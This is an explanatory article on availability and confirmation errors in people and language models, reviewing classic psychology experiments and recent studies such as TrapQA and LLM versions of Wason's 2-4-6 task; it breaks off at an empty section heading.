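# Availability and confirmation errors in AI systems, and whether they come from biology, network design or training data

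## What are availability and confirmation errors, and where could a machine get them?

An availability error is misjudging how common or likely something is because examples of it come easily to mind. A confirmation error is seeking evidence that fits what one already believes, or giving such evidence too much weight. Psychologists described both errors in people decades before anyone could look for them in machines. Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, now give answers that resemble both errors, although they have no body or evolutionary past. The cause of this resemblance is unsettled, and could be human biology, the way learning systems work, the text the models learn from, or the problems that people and machines both have to solve.

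### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

In their best-known test, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether a letter such as K is more likely to appear first or third in a word of three or more letters picked at random from an English text. Words that begin with K come to mind faster, but a typical text contains about twice as many with K in third place. The test used K, L, N, R and V, all of which are more common in third place. Of the 152 people, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate was a ratio of two to one in favor of the first position. In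 a variant of the study, paying people for accuracy did not change the result.

A second experiment used lists of 39 recorded names. Each list mixed 19 very famous people of one sex, such as Richard Nixon or Elizabeth Taylor, with 20 less famous people of the other. Some listeners wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. In a third study, listeners heard associated word pairs, such as knife–fork, as often as unassociated ones, such as head–fork, but judged that the associated pairs had occurred more often.

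The letter result is the weakest of these. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, found only one published replication, a one-page article. They also took up an older objection, that the five letters are untypical, since 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first place than in third. Someone who knew only this would sensibly guess "first" for K. They then ran their own studies in German, comparing first with second position over a wider set of letters. They first measured ease of recall, which Tversky and Kahneman had assumed for letters but not measured. Students had ten seconds to produce words with a certain letter in a certain place, and the median share of first-position words was at least half for every letter. If people judged by ease, they should have leaned towards the first position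 even for C, which in German takes first place only about 10% of the time. Instead, their judgments generally followed the true proportions, although they overestimated the low ones and underestimated the high ones.

A popular extension of the idea, that news coverage leads people to overestimate dramatic risks, has also held up poorly. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues reported that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and that newspapers over-report the same causes. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed their data together with two later datasets from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three datasets, but people overestimated them only in the original data. Further analyses suggest that people judge such risks more by recalling cases among people they know than by what they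 have seen in the news.

The name lists are stronger evidence because Tversky and Kahneman measured recall separately and knew the true count from the recording. On that evidence, availability errors are real, but people do not simply repeat what they have encountered most often. That distinction matters for a machine that learns only from text.

### Testing what should fit

The standard experiment on confirmation comes from *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these followed a simple rule. The students had to discover the rule by writing their own triples, with a reason for each. Wason told them after every triple whether it followed the rule, and asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

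Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one never announced a rule. Ten of the 22 were correct on their second attempt. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the task for language models, reports that 21 students eventually found the rule.

The students' record sheets show how the failure happened. One 19-year-old tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. She heard "yes" four times and announced that each number is two more than the last. Her next three announcements were also wrong, all versions of "add the same amount each time", and she reached the right rule on her fifth. A student whose first announcement was right began in much the same way but soon tried 6 4 2, which did not fit the rule, and then 2 6 8 and 8 54 98, which did.

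Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, distinguish positive tests, which use triples that should fit the current guess, from negative tests, which use triples that should not. Every triple that goes up in twos also fits Wason's rule that the numbers go up, so a student who guesses "up in twos" and runs only positive tests will always hear "yes". A negative test such as 2 4 7 also gets a "yes", but it would have got a "no" if the guess were right, so the student learns that the guess is wrong. Wason chose his rule so that positive tests would not expose the mistake. With other rules they can expose a wrong guess just as well as negative tests, so the habit of running positive tests is not always an error.

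Wason measured the students' behaviour by dividing the number of triples incompatible with their stated reasons by the number that were compatible. Researchers now call this the I:C ratio and treat a low value as a sign of confirmation error. The six students whose first answer was right averaged 1.79, while the 22 who were wrong averaged 0.24. The successful students also tried more triples before answering, an average of 8.0 compared with 3.68.

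A model and a student with the same ratio have not necessarily behaved in the same way, because the two ratios are calculated differently. Wason compared each reason with its own triple and with every later one. The student who was right first time gave "even numbers increasing in two's" as her reason for 8 10 12. Her next triple was 2 6 10, and her reason was even numbers increasing in fours. That was a positive test of her new guess, but it counted as incompatible with the old one. A student could therefore get a high ratio by changing guesses often, without running any negative tests. Jhaveri and her co-authors compare each of a model's tests only with its current guess.

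### Two forms of confirmation error

The students in the 2-4-6 task went wrong in choosing which questions to ask, which they could do without misreading any answer. "Confirmation bias" also covers a different fault, judging the evidence one already has more harshly when it is unwelcome. For example, a reader might go through two equally sound studies and find flaws only in the one she disagrees with. Klayman and Ha noted that the term had come to mean different things to different investigators. The definition in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* covers both faults, since it describes agents that seek out or overweight evidence in line with their beliefs.

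In *On a generality of confirmation bias*, Teovanović and Berthet gave 200 people nine tasks. These were adapted from three classic experiments, including the 2-4-6 task, each modified to measure bias in searching for evidence, weighing it and remembering it. Bias in search was large, at 1.18 standard deviations. Bias in weighing was much smaller, at 0.31, though Teovanović and Berthet point out that all three experiments were originally built to measure search. People who were biased in one way were only somewhat more likely to be biased in another, with an average correlation of 0.22 among the nine scores. The best-fitting statistical model treated search, weighing and memory as three related but separate tendencies.

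Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle (2024), in *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias*, also tested 200 people on nine tasks, but argued for a common factor "at least to some extent". The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, scores for the same form of the bias agree better than scores from the same experiment, and neither paper justifies inferring how someone weighs evidence from how they look for it.

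The same caution applies to machines, probably more strongly. A model could choose one-sided tests and still draw the right conclusion from each result. A model that receives all its evidence in a single prompt has no tests to choose, so such an experiment can only reveal the weighing form of the error.

### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, it picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

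The architecture is the network's fixed design, meaning how its parts connect and how they process input. Most current language models use some version of the transformer, in which the calculation at each point in a text draws on earlier points. The network calculates how much to draw on each of them anew for each text. Engineers choose the architecture, but training sets the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, which start out more or less random.

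Training needs a quantity to improve, the training objective. For a language model it is accuracy in predicting the next word, which developers usually express as a loss to be made as small as possible:

L = − Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next word, wₜ, given all the words before it. The sum runs over the corpus, the text the model learns from, which consists largely of web pages, books, articles and computer code written by people.

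Suppose the words "killed by a" occur 100 times in a language model's training corpus, followed by "shark" 80 times and "cow" 20 times. If the model gives "shark" the probability p and "cow" the rest, its loss on these passages is −80 log p − 20 log(1 − p). The loss is smallest at p = 0.8, which matches how often writers mention each animal in this context, regardless of how many people each actually kills. A large corpus also contains accident statistics, and a model may well use them when someone asks a direct question about risk. But next-word prediction does not by itself include anything like the discount that Pachur thinks people apply to the news. The definition of an availability error therefore has to be a little broader for a machine, so that it's enough for examples to have appeared often in the training data, even if they don't "come to mind".

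Prediction of this kind over a huge corpus is called pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Instruction tuning then trains it further on examples of requests and good answers. Developers commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more probable. An answer may count as successful because human raters liked it or because a program verified that it was correct.

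After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but it can still learn from the text in its prompt. For example, given a few words in an invented code with their translations, it may translate the next one. This is called in-context learning, and it makes an experiment like Tversky and Kahneman's name lists possible with a machine. The list would be in the prompt, while the fame of the names would come from pretraining. If the model miscounted in favour of the famous names, what it learned in pretraining would be overriding the list in the prompt.

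### Where the errors could come from

If a model doing the 2-4-6 task keeps proposing triples that go up in twos, the cause could lie in at least six places.

- Inherited biology. Evolution may have given people dispositions that produce the error, such as a reluctance to be proved wrong. A model inherits none of these, though it may copy their results.
- Architecture. The way a network stores and combines information could favour whatever is frequent, recent or already stated, even if the training text were perfectly balanced.
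- The training objective. A system that learns to continue text plausibly may carry on in the direction of its own earlier guess, because consistent text is easier to predict than text that changes its mind.
- Human-written text. If people mostly argue for what they believe and illustrate rules with cases that fit, a good predictor of their writing will do likewise. The corpus may also contain accounts of these very experiments, so a model can repeat a classic answer, right or wrong, because it has read about it.
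- Later tuning. Human raters may prefer confident answers that agree with them, and the examples in an instruction dataset have habits of their own.
- The task. Some problems reward the behaviour, and any competent learner would then come to show it, with or without a brain.

These sources can act together, and some also apply to people. Wason considered whether his students had seen so many puzzles in which a series of numbers has one correct continuation that they assumed the first rule that fit was the only one. That would be an effect of schooling, and the closest equivalent in a machine would be an effect of training data.

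The first two items on the list also overlap as people ordinarily use the words. A brain is a learning architecture too, since it is a network of cells whose connections change with experience. If every error a brain makes counts as biological, then "biology or architecture?" has no answer, because the human case is always both. The question is useful only if "biology" has a narrower meaning, namely what evolution or the body supplies beyond a general ability to learn. Fear of snakes, hunger and the wish to keep one's standing in a group would then count as biological, but a tendency that any network of limited size develops when it learns from examples would not, even though in people it occurs in living cells.

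Under the narrower meaning, if a language model makes a human-like error, a body is not needed at the moment the error occurs. Biology could still have played a part, because the people who wrote the training text had bodies and an evolutionary past, and the text reflects whatever effects these had on their judgment.

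## Do language models favour what is mentioned most?

A language model can encounter something often in its training corpus, where a phrase may occur thousands of times, or in the prompt, where it may have appeared a few lines earlier. Either could make an answer "available", but the explanations differ. The corpus affects answers through what pretraining stored in the weights, and the prompt does so through how the network uses the text it is given. Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues test for the two effects separately in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*. "Common token bias" is a preference for words that are frequent in general text, and "majority class bias" is a preference for whichever answer occurs most often among the examples in the prompt.

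### Early tests on Codex and GPT-3.5

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to provoke an availability error in Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs from English descriptions. They reasoned that programmers usually transform each number before combining the results, as when they square two numbers and add the squares to find a distance. The reverse order, adding first and then squaring the sum, should be rarer on GitHub, the code-sharing site that supplied Codex's training programs. If Codex favours patterns that are common in its training data, it should do better with the usual order, and should mistakenly use that order when a user asks for the reverse.

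Jones and Steinhardt tried all twelve combinations of three operations on pairs of numbers (sum, difference, product) with four on single numbers (square, cube, quadruple, square root). Codex was right 50% of the time (about six of the twelve programs) when the single-number operation came first, as is usual, and 17% of the time (about two) when the order was reversed. When Codex got the reverse order wrong, 75% of its outputs were the program for the usual order. For example, when asked to square the sum of the inputs, Codex correctly named its function "square_sum" but wrote code that squares each input before adding.

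The result fits an availability account, but the frequencies that account relies on are guesses, because Jones and Steinhardt did not count how often each order appears on GitHub. The function name may also have influenced the output. "Square sum" could easily mean a sum of squares, and once Codex had written the name, it was continuing text that included it. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that programs on GitHub may match their function names more closely than the English descriptions next to them.

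In another experiment in the same paper, Jones and Steinhardt put an unrelated, unfinished function before each of 164 standard programming problems. When that function ended in a line that only reports that the code has not been written yet, Codex repeated the line in 91.7% of its answers, up from 1.4%, and its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 2.4%. They present this as a framing effect, but an effect of availability in the prompt would look the same. In both experiments, though, Codex wrote programs and never had to estimate how common or likely anything was, so the comparison with the human error is an analogy.

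Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, in a format closer to the psychologists'. Their prompt described a choice between two phones. Phone B was cheaper and experts rated it slightly higher, but the boss's brother had bought one and it broke within a week. GPT-3.5 chose phone A in all 20 trials, as did 14 of 20 people. The reason given, both by GPT-3.5 and by the people who chose phone A, was that phone B was riskier.

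All the information in this experiment was in the prompt, so it provides no evidence about the corpus. It is also weak evidence about the prompt. Suri and colleagues report no version without the anecdote, so the anecdote's effect on the model's choice is unknown. All 20 trials asked one model the same question, which is much less informative than asking 20 different questions.

Suri and colleagues wrote new questions because ChatGPT may have been trained on well-known ones. It had at first failed the Linda problem, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The day after Suri posted about this on social media, ChatGPT gave the right answer, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it further on human feedback. Later papers, including *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) and *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), assembled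 much larger sets of short scenarios.

### Having a fact and failing to use it

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrapQA, a test that can distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that has the fact but does not use it. The larger of the test's two parts is about scientists. Hu and colleagues collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, removed the names, and picked out the pairs whose remaining details were most alike. For each pair, Google's Gemini model wrote a short description that fits both people, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. Filtering left 2,925 questions.

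One question describes a theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein won the prize, so the answer is Witten.

Hu and colleagues tested four models from late 2025 and early 2026, each with less and with more "thinking", meaning reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. None of the models could search the web. Each model answered every question in two versions, one with only the two scientists' names and one with full profiles of both. In separate conversations, it also answered two yes-or-no probes, for example whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did.

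| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles given | Errors, names only, where both probes were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 0.17% | 18.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 0.00% | 2.62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 3.38% | 34.46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 0.00% | 6.04% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 0.00% | 2.01% |
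| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 0.00% | 2.59% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 0.00% | 7.91% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 0.00% | 6.25% |

Guessing would give 50% errors, so DeepSeek without reasoning did only moderately better than chance. The errors almost disappeared when the prompt included the profiles, so the models can compare two people when given the facts. The last column shows that missing knowledge explains only part of the errors. Claude at low thinking answered both probes correctly on 76.34% of the questions, but still chose the wrong scientist on nearly a fifth of those. Depending on the setting, between 36.26% and 80.43% of all errors came on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly.

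Lucky guesses on the probes can explain little of this. One scientist in each pair fits the decisive fact and the other does not, so a model that guessed both answers independently would get both right as often as it got both wrong. Claude at low thinking got both right on 2,233 questions and both wrong on 25. DeepSeek without reasoning got both right on 1,741 and both wrong on 51.

Why the models fail to use what they know is less clear. Hu and colleagues think that strong associations from the corpus mislead them. But choosing between two scientists also takes more steps than answering a yes-or-no question. The model has to retrieve a fact about each person, compare the facts and account for the word "never", and it could make a mistake at any step. Claude and DeepSeek made far fewer errors when they wrote out more reasoning, which fits this simpler explanation at least as well as Hu and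 colleagues' explanation. GPT gained little from more reasoning, and Gemini did slightly worse with it. Gemini's low error rates call for some caution because Gemini wrote the questions.

Ten questions that all eight settings got wrong are better evidence for a shared association. In one, every setting chose the chemist Frances Arnold over Jennifer Doudna, where the deciding fact concerned an award. If the settings erred independently at the rates in the table, we would expect practically no such questions. Similar corpora could have given all four models the same misleading association, but a few unusually hard questions or mistakes in the answer key would produce the same result.

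The other part of TrapQA consists of 500 everyday questions with two options each. Hu and colleagues started from a large collection of people's word associations and had GPT write situations in which the action that comes to mind first is the wrong one. They based the questions on the example of a car wash 50 metres away. Many models advise walking there, presumably because short distances are associated with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. In one question from the set, an inspector is waiting to test a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer over or walk there without it. Gemini got 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek 36.4%.

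Here the prompt contains the deciding fact, so the models did not have to recall anything about a particular person. The tempting answers come from human associations, so it is plausible that people would sometimes choose them too. But Hu and colleagues did not test people, so it is unknown how closely the models' errors resemble human ones.

### What the theorem proves

Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of how frequency could cause such errors. It treats a model as a reasoner who starts with prior odds, the odds before seeing any evidence, and whose prior odds are frequencies in the pretraining corpus. A feature of the prompt that stands out, which they call a key, brings up something the model has learned to do with it, which they call a task. Each pairing of a key with a task has a prior, π, which reflects how often the two occurred together in the corpus. In a trap question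 one pairing leads to the correct answer, while a more frequent one, the shortcut, leads to the wrong answer. The theorem states that, approximately,

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≥ [π(shortcut) / π(correct)] × [a(shortcut) / a(correct)]

Here, *a* is the probability that an active pairing produces its own answer. Hu and colleagues assume that this probability is at least as high for the shortcut as for the correct pairing, so the second fraction is at least 1.

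One of their examples describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, and the options are Einstein and Enrico Fermi. Suppose the corpus contained the pairing that leads to Einstein 9,000 times and the one that leads to Fermi 1,000 times. If both pairings produce their answers equally reliably, the model has a 90% probability of wrongly answering Einstein.

A sensible reasoner would then adjust those odds for the wording of the prompt. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how much better the prompt fits one pairing than the other. Suppose the words "did not" make the prompt fit the Fermi pairing 20 times better. The odds for Einstein then fall from 9:1 to 9:20, and the model gives the right answer with a probability of about 69%. With a 9:1 prior, the more frequent pairing stays more likely only if the prompt favours the correct pairing by a factor of less than 9.

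The theorem leaves out this adjustment. Two of its assumptions are that, once the candidates are fixed, the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two keys or of the two tasks. In the example, this replaces the factor of 20 with a factor of 1. Hu and colleagues write that the shortcut can win even if the prompt contains correct evidence, but this is true in their model only because they assume that the evidence has no effect. They also define the shortcut as the more frequent pairing, so its win follows almost directly from the premises. The theorem therefore cannot settle whether frequency overrides evidence in a real language model.

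They defend the assumptions as describing cases where the two keys rarely occurred together in the corpus, so the model would have had no chance to learn which one matters when both are present. They also say that evidence from the prompt can matter in general, and an appendix gives a version that allows for it. In that version, the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each pairing by at most a factor of B, so the odds for the shortcut are at least the prior odds divided by B². With prior odds of 9 to 1, the shortcut is guaranteed to dominate only if B is below 3. Evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 20 requires a B of at least 4.5, which is too large for that guarantee.

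This second version does make a claim about frequency relative to evidence, but testing it would require knowing both B and the frequencies in the corpus. Hu and colleagues had neither. They state that they did not measure the relevant frequencies because the companies do not disclose their training data. Their results suggest that evidence in the prompt can have a large effect, since adding the profiles cut DeepSeek's error rate from 37.23% to 3.38% and brought most of the other models' rates to zero.

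### Fame does not explain the errors

Hu and colleagues tested the simplest frequency explanation, that models choose whichever scientist they have read more about. They measured fame by combining the length of a scientist's Wikipedia page with its number of views and external links. The wrong candidate was the more famous of the two in 61.30% of all questions, but in only 44.64% to 57.12% of the questions the models got wrong, depending on the setting. If fame attracted wrong answers, the share should have been higher among the errors.

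Error rates were lower at every setting when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Claude at low thinking was wrong on 17.40% of these questions and 34.19% of the others. For GPT at high thinking, the figures were 8.20% and 13.52%. This is the opposite of what Tversky and Kahneman found with their lists of names, although their listeners had to compare numbers and the models had to identify a person.

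Frequent mentions of a person in the training data can have two opposing effects. They make the name a more likely answer, but they also give the model more facts about the person, including the one that rules them out. The training data probably includes many statements that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, which makes him easy to eliminate. The fame result could therefore hide a bias towards familiar names.

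Another result makes a hidden preference for familiar names less likely. On some questions, a model gave the same answer to both probes, for instance that both scientists had won the prize, so those answers gave no basis for choosing between the two. A preference for the familiar name should have been easiest to see in these cases, but the models chose the more famous scientist in only 44.68% to 50.00% of them.

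Hu and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from particular associations, such as one between a person and an award or a university, rather than from fame itself. This is plausible, and it would mean that the frequency account could still hold in a more specific form. But it depends on frequencies that nobody has counted, as does the Codex result.

### When frequency is good evidence

Even if a model relies on frequency, this is not necessarily an error. Judging by ease of recall usually works well for people, and judging by frequency in text may also work well for a model.

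Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured how prevalent each answer option was in Wikipedia for exam questions on biopsychology, immunopharmacology and school science. Without using the question, they retrieved the five passages closest to each set of options and assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. An option's prevalence was its share of the five passages. Someone who always picked the most prevalent option, without reading the question, would beat random guessing by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points. On the school science questions, which have four options each, this strategy would get 34.0% correct instead of 25%.

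Frequency is therefore a real but weak cue, and it depends on which texts are counted and who wrote the wrong options. The correct options were also more common in textbooks, but not consistently so in BEIR, a larger and more mixed collection that includes news articles and forum threads. When Google's Gemma 4 model wrote new wrong options for the school science questions, picking the most common option was right only 20.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

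Zotos and colleagues also repeated the retrieval with the question included. The most prevalent option was then correct 38.2% to 68.7% of the time, depending on the question set. The retrieved passages were now about the subject of the question, so the method became a crude way of looking up the answer. It was also closer to next-word prediction, which depends on context too. A well-trained model that relies on frequency in this context-dependent sense is using most of the evidence it has.

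Their study also gives a reason to doubt that a term's frequency in a corpus reflects how easily it comes to people's minds. They showed 106 people the options without the questions and asked which term most members of the public would recognise. If anything, people tended to choose the options that were less prevalent in Wikipedia, although the correlation was weak and, in many of the sets, not statistically significant. This may be partly because most of the terms were technical. "Cone", for example, names a cell in the eye, but people know the word from traffic cones. Zotos and colleagues also suggest, more generally, that writers leave out what everyone knows. They cite an earlier count in which "green banana" appeared 332% more often in Google's collection of books than "yellow banana". A model that followed its corpus too closely would therefore overrate unusual things that people write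 about, which are not necessarily the things they recall most easily.

The strongest claim of an availability error from training data, and the main objection to it, concern a much smaller model. Lin and Ng (2023), in *Mind the Biases*, trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to read a sentence about two drugs and assign it to one of five classes. Four of them are types of interaction, and the fifth, "negative", means that the sentence reports no interaction. In the data, 85.2% of the pairs are negative. Lin and Ng then took 100 sentences, 20 from each class, and replaced the medical terms with "N/A". They argued that an unbiased model can only guess at random when the content is missing, so it should choose each class 20% of the time. Their bias score for a class is the distance from that figure:

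score = | share of blanked sentences that the model assigns to the class − 1/5 |

The score for the negative class was 52.0 percentage points, which means BERT labelled 72% of the blanked sentences negative. Lin and Ng describe the pattern as similar to availability bias.

The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), he lists this case among several alleged biases that he thinks can be given a rational explanation. He proposes in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that a bias has to violate a genuine norm of good reasoning, and that a model shows one only if a person who did the same thing would be biased.

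By that standard, Lin and Ng's score is hard to defend. Suppose a pharmacist studied the same 25,296 training examples and then had to classify a sentence with its medical terms blanked out. She would know that about 85% of such pairs are negative, so "negative" would be a sensible answer. If she matched her answers to the proportions she had learned, she would score 65.2, which is worse than BERT. If she maximised her accuracy by always answering "negative", she would score 80, the worst result the measure allows. She could score zero only by ignoring what she had learned about how common interactions are.

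Lin and Ng have better evidence in BERT's answers to complete sentences. When the drugs did interact, BERT's most common mistake was to label the pair negative. But a careful reader who knew how common each label was would probably make the same mistake on an ambiguous sentence. To show an availability error, Lin and Ng would have to find sentences that state an interaction clearly enough to outweigh the label frequencies, and show that BERT still labels them negative.

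TrapQA comes closer to meeting that requirement. Its descriptions rule out one of the two scientists, so even well-founded prior odds cannot justify choosing that person when the model can state the excluding fact. Such answers are clearly errors, but it is uncertain whether frequency caused them. For BERT, the influence of the training proportions is fairly clear, but much of the behaviour is reasonable.

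A correct judgement of what is most likely can still lead to a bad decision when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that missing a real drug interaction does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If a doctor knows only the proportions in this dataset, the chance that a given pair of drugs interacts is 14.8%. Counting the harm of a false alarm as 1, the expected harm is 1.48 for saying "no interaction" and 0.85 for giving a warning. The doctor should give the warning, although "no interaction" is much more likely to be true.

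## Do language models test their guesses only with cases that fit?

Wason's students chose their own evidence, and most of them chose triples that fit the rule they had in mind. Jhaveri and colleagues let language models choose their own evidence too, in a larger version of the 2-4-6 task. A game starts with three whole numbers between −99 and 100 that fit a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the rule, proposes a triple and learns whether that triple fits the hidden rule.

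The 80 test games use 16 rules in four groups, and each starting triple fits all four rules of its group. For example, the triple −1, −81, −91 fits the rules "all end in 1", "all are negative", "the numbers descend" and "the third number is the smallest". Each of these is the hidden rule in one game, so a model cannot tell from the starting triple which one is right. Unlike Wason's students, the models get no feedback on whether a stated guess is correct. A game counts as solved if any guess matches the rule, even if the model later drops that guess.

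The I:C ratio pools the tests from all games:

I:C = Σ Iₑ / Σ Cₑ

Iₑ is the number of tests in game e that the model's current guess rules out, and Cₑ is the number it allows. The count stops at the first correct guess, or after 45 tests if there is none. A second language model turns each guess into a short program that checks whether a triple fits the guess. One of the researchers checked 200 of these results by hand and agreed with 197. A ratio of 1 means equal numbers of positive and negative tests, and a ratio of 0.5 means that one test in three was negative.

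Each model played the game with three different prompts. The plain prompt only explains the game. The other two adapt methods that had helped people with Wason's task. The Think-in-Opposites prompt instructs the model to pick one feature of the example, build a triple that is opposite in that feature and test whether it still fits. The Dual-Goal prompt instructs the model to state two rules, one for triples that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for all other triples, called MED.

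| Model | Solved: plain | Solved: Opposites | Solved: Dual-Goal | I:C: plain | I:C: Opposites | I:C: Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without reasoning* | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 6% | 8% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 29% | 13% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 36% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 38% | 20% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 14% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
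| *With reasoning* | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 36% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 48% | 58% | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 61% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 46% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 59% | 58% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

These are eight models, though Jhaveri and colleagues count eleven because three played both with and without written-out reasoning. All eight are from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

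With the plain prompt, every ratio is below 1, so all the models ran more positive tests than negative ones. Some models gained almost nothing from testing. For example, GPT-4o solved nine games, all with its first guess, before it had tested anything.

### More success with fewer negative tests

Jhaveri and colleagues' table supports the claim in their introduction that recent models with longer reasoning solve more games, but not the claim that these models also show less confirmation bias. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its I:C ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, or from one negative test in three to one in eight. The ratio also fell in the two smaller Qwen3 models. Across the whole table, the plain-prompt ratio averages about 0.30 with reasoning and 0.44 without. Later in the paper, Jhaveri and colleagues note that reasoning did not raise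 the ratio in the Qwen3 models, and conclude that its benefits must come from something else.

The benefit of reasoning is larger than the rise from 33% to 41% suggests. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 18 games with its first guess and 8 of the other 62 after testing. With reasoning, it solved 12 with its first guess and 21 of the other 68 after testing. Its success rate after testing therefore more than doubled, from 13% to 31%, even though it ran a much smaller share of the tests that Wason recommended. Perhaps reasoning helps a model think of better guesses from the same answers.

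Across models and prompts, higher ratios are associated with more solved games, both with and without reasoning. Part of this association may arise because failing lowers the ratio, since a model stuck on a wrong guess keeps adding tests until round 45. Qwen3-32B with reasoning ran 2,115 tests in the 47 games it failed, but only about 11 tests in each game it solved. Its ratio of 0.14 therefore mostly describes its behavior in failed games.

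Comparing each model's solved games with its own unsolved ones avoids some of this problem. With the plain prompt, Gemini had a ratio of 0.85 in solved games and 0.56 in unsolved ones, and QwQ had 0.66 and 0.31. But Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B had lower ratios in the games they solved than in the games they didn't, with and without reasoning. Excluding GPT-4o, which solved nothing by testing, the ratio was higher in solved games in six cases and lower in four.

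### Why the remedies work

Jhaveri and colleagues report that average success rose from 42% to 56%, but this covers only the six rows with reasoning, averaged over the two remedies. Over all eleven rows, success rose from about 32% to 41% with Think-in-Opposites and to 37% with Dual-Goal. Without reasoning, Dual-Goal lowered the average from 19% to 13%. Qwen3-32B dropped from 33% to 10% and solved nothing after its first guess, possibly because tracking two rules is hard for a model that has to answer immediately.

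The remedies changed only the prompt and kept the same games and models, so they give better evidence of cause than a correlation between models does. They show that the prompt caused the improvement, but not that it did so through extra negative tests. QwQ solved 59% of its games with Think-in-Opposites, up from 50%, although its ratio barely changed (0.36 to 0.37). The instruction to reverse a feature may instead help by producing more varied triples, which can be informative whether or not they fit the guess.

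Dual-Goal may instead leave the habit of positive testing unchanged and give models a second rule to test. Klayman and Ha recount the original experiment with people, which Ryan Tweney and colleagues published in 1980. The people who had to find both a DAX rule and a MED rule ran even fewer negative tests than usual but were much more successful. They treated the two rules as separate guesses and ran positive tests of each. A triple chosen as a good example of MED should not be DAX, so it counts as a negative test in the I:C ratio.

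A smaller experiment in the same paper points to a further cause of low ratios. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning enabled, a list of twelve candidate rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests per game. Even with the plain prompt, Qwen3-32B had a ratio of 1.00, compared with 0.14 in the main games, and solved 77% of the games. Think-in-Opposites raised the ratio to 2.05 but raised success by only two percentage points.

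The shorter games prevent an exact comparison, but the size of the change is still informative. A model given a list of rival rules can look for a triple that fits one rule but not another, and such a triple will often be a negative test of its current guess. In the main games the model has to think of rival rules itself, so a low ratio there could mean that it had no other rule in mind rather than that it avoided evidence against its guess.

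### Training the habit into a model

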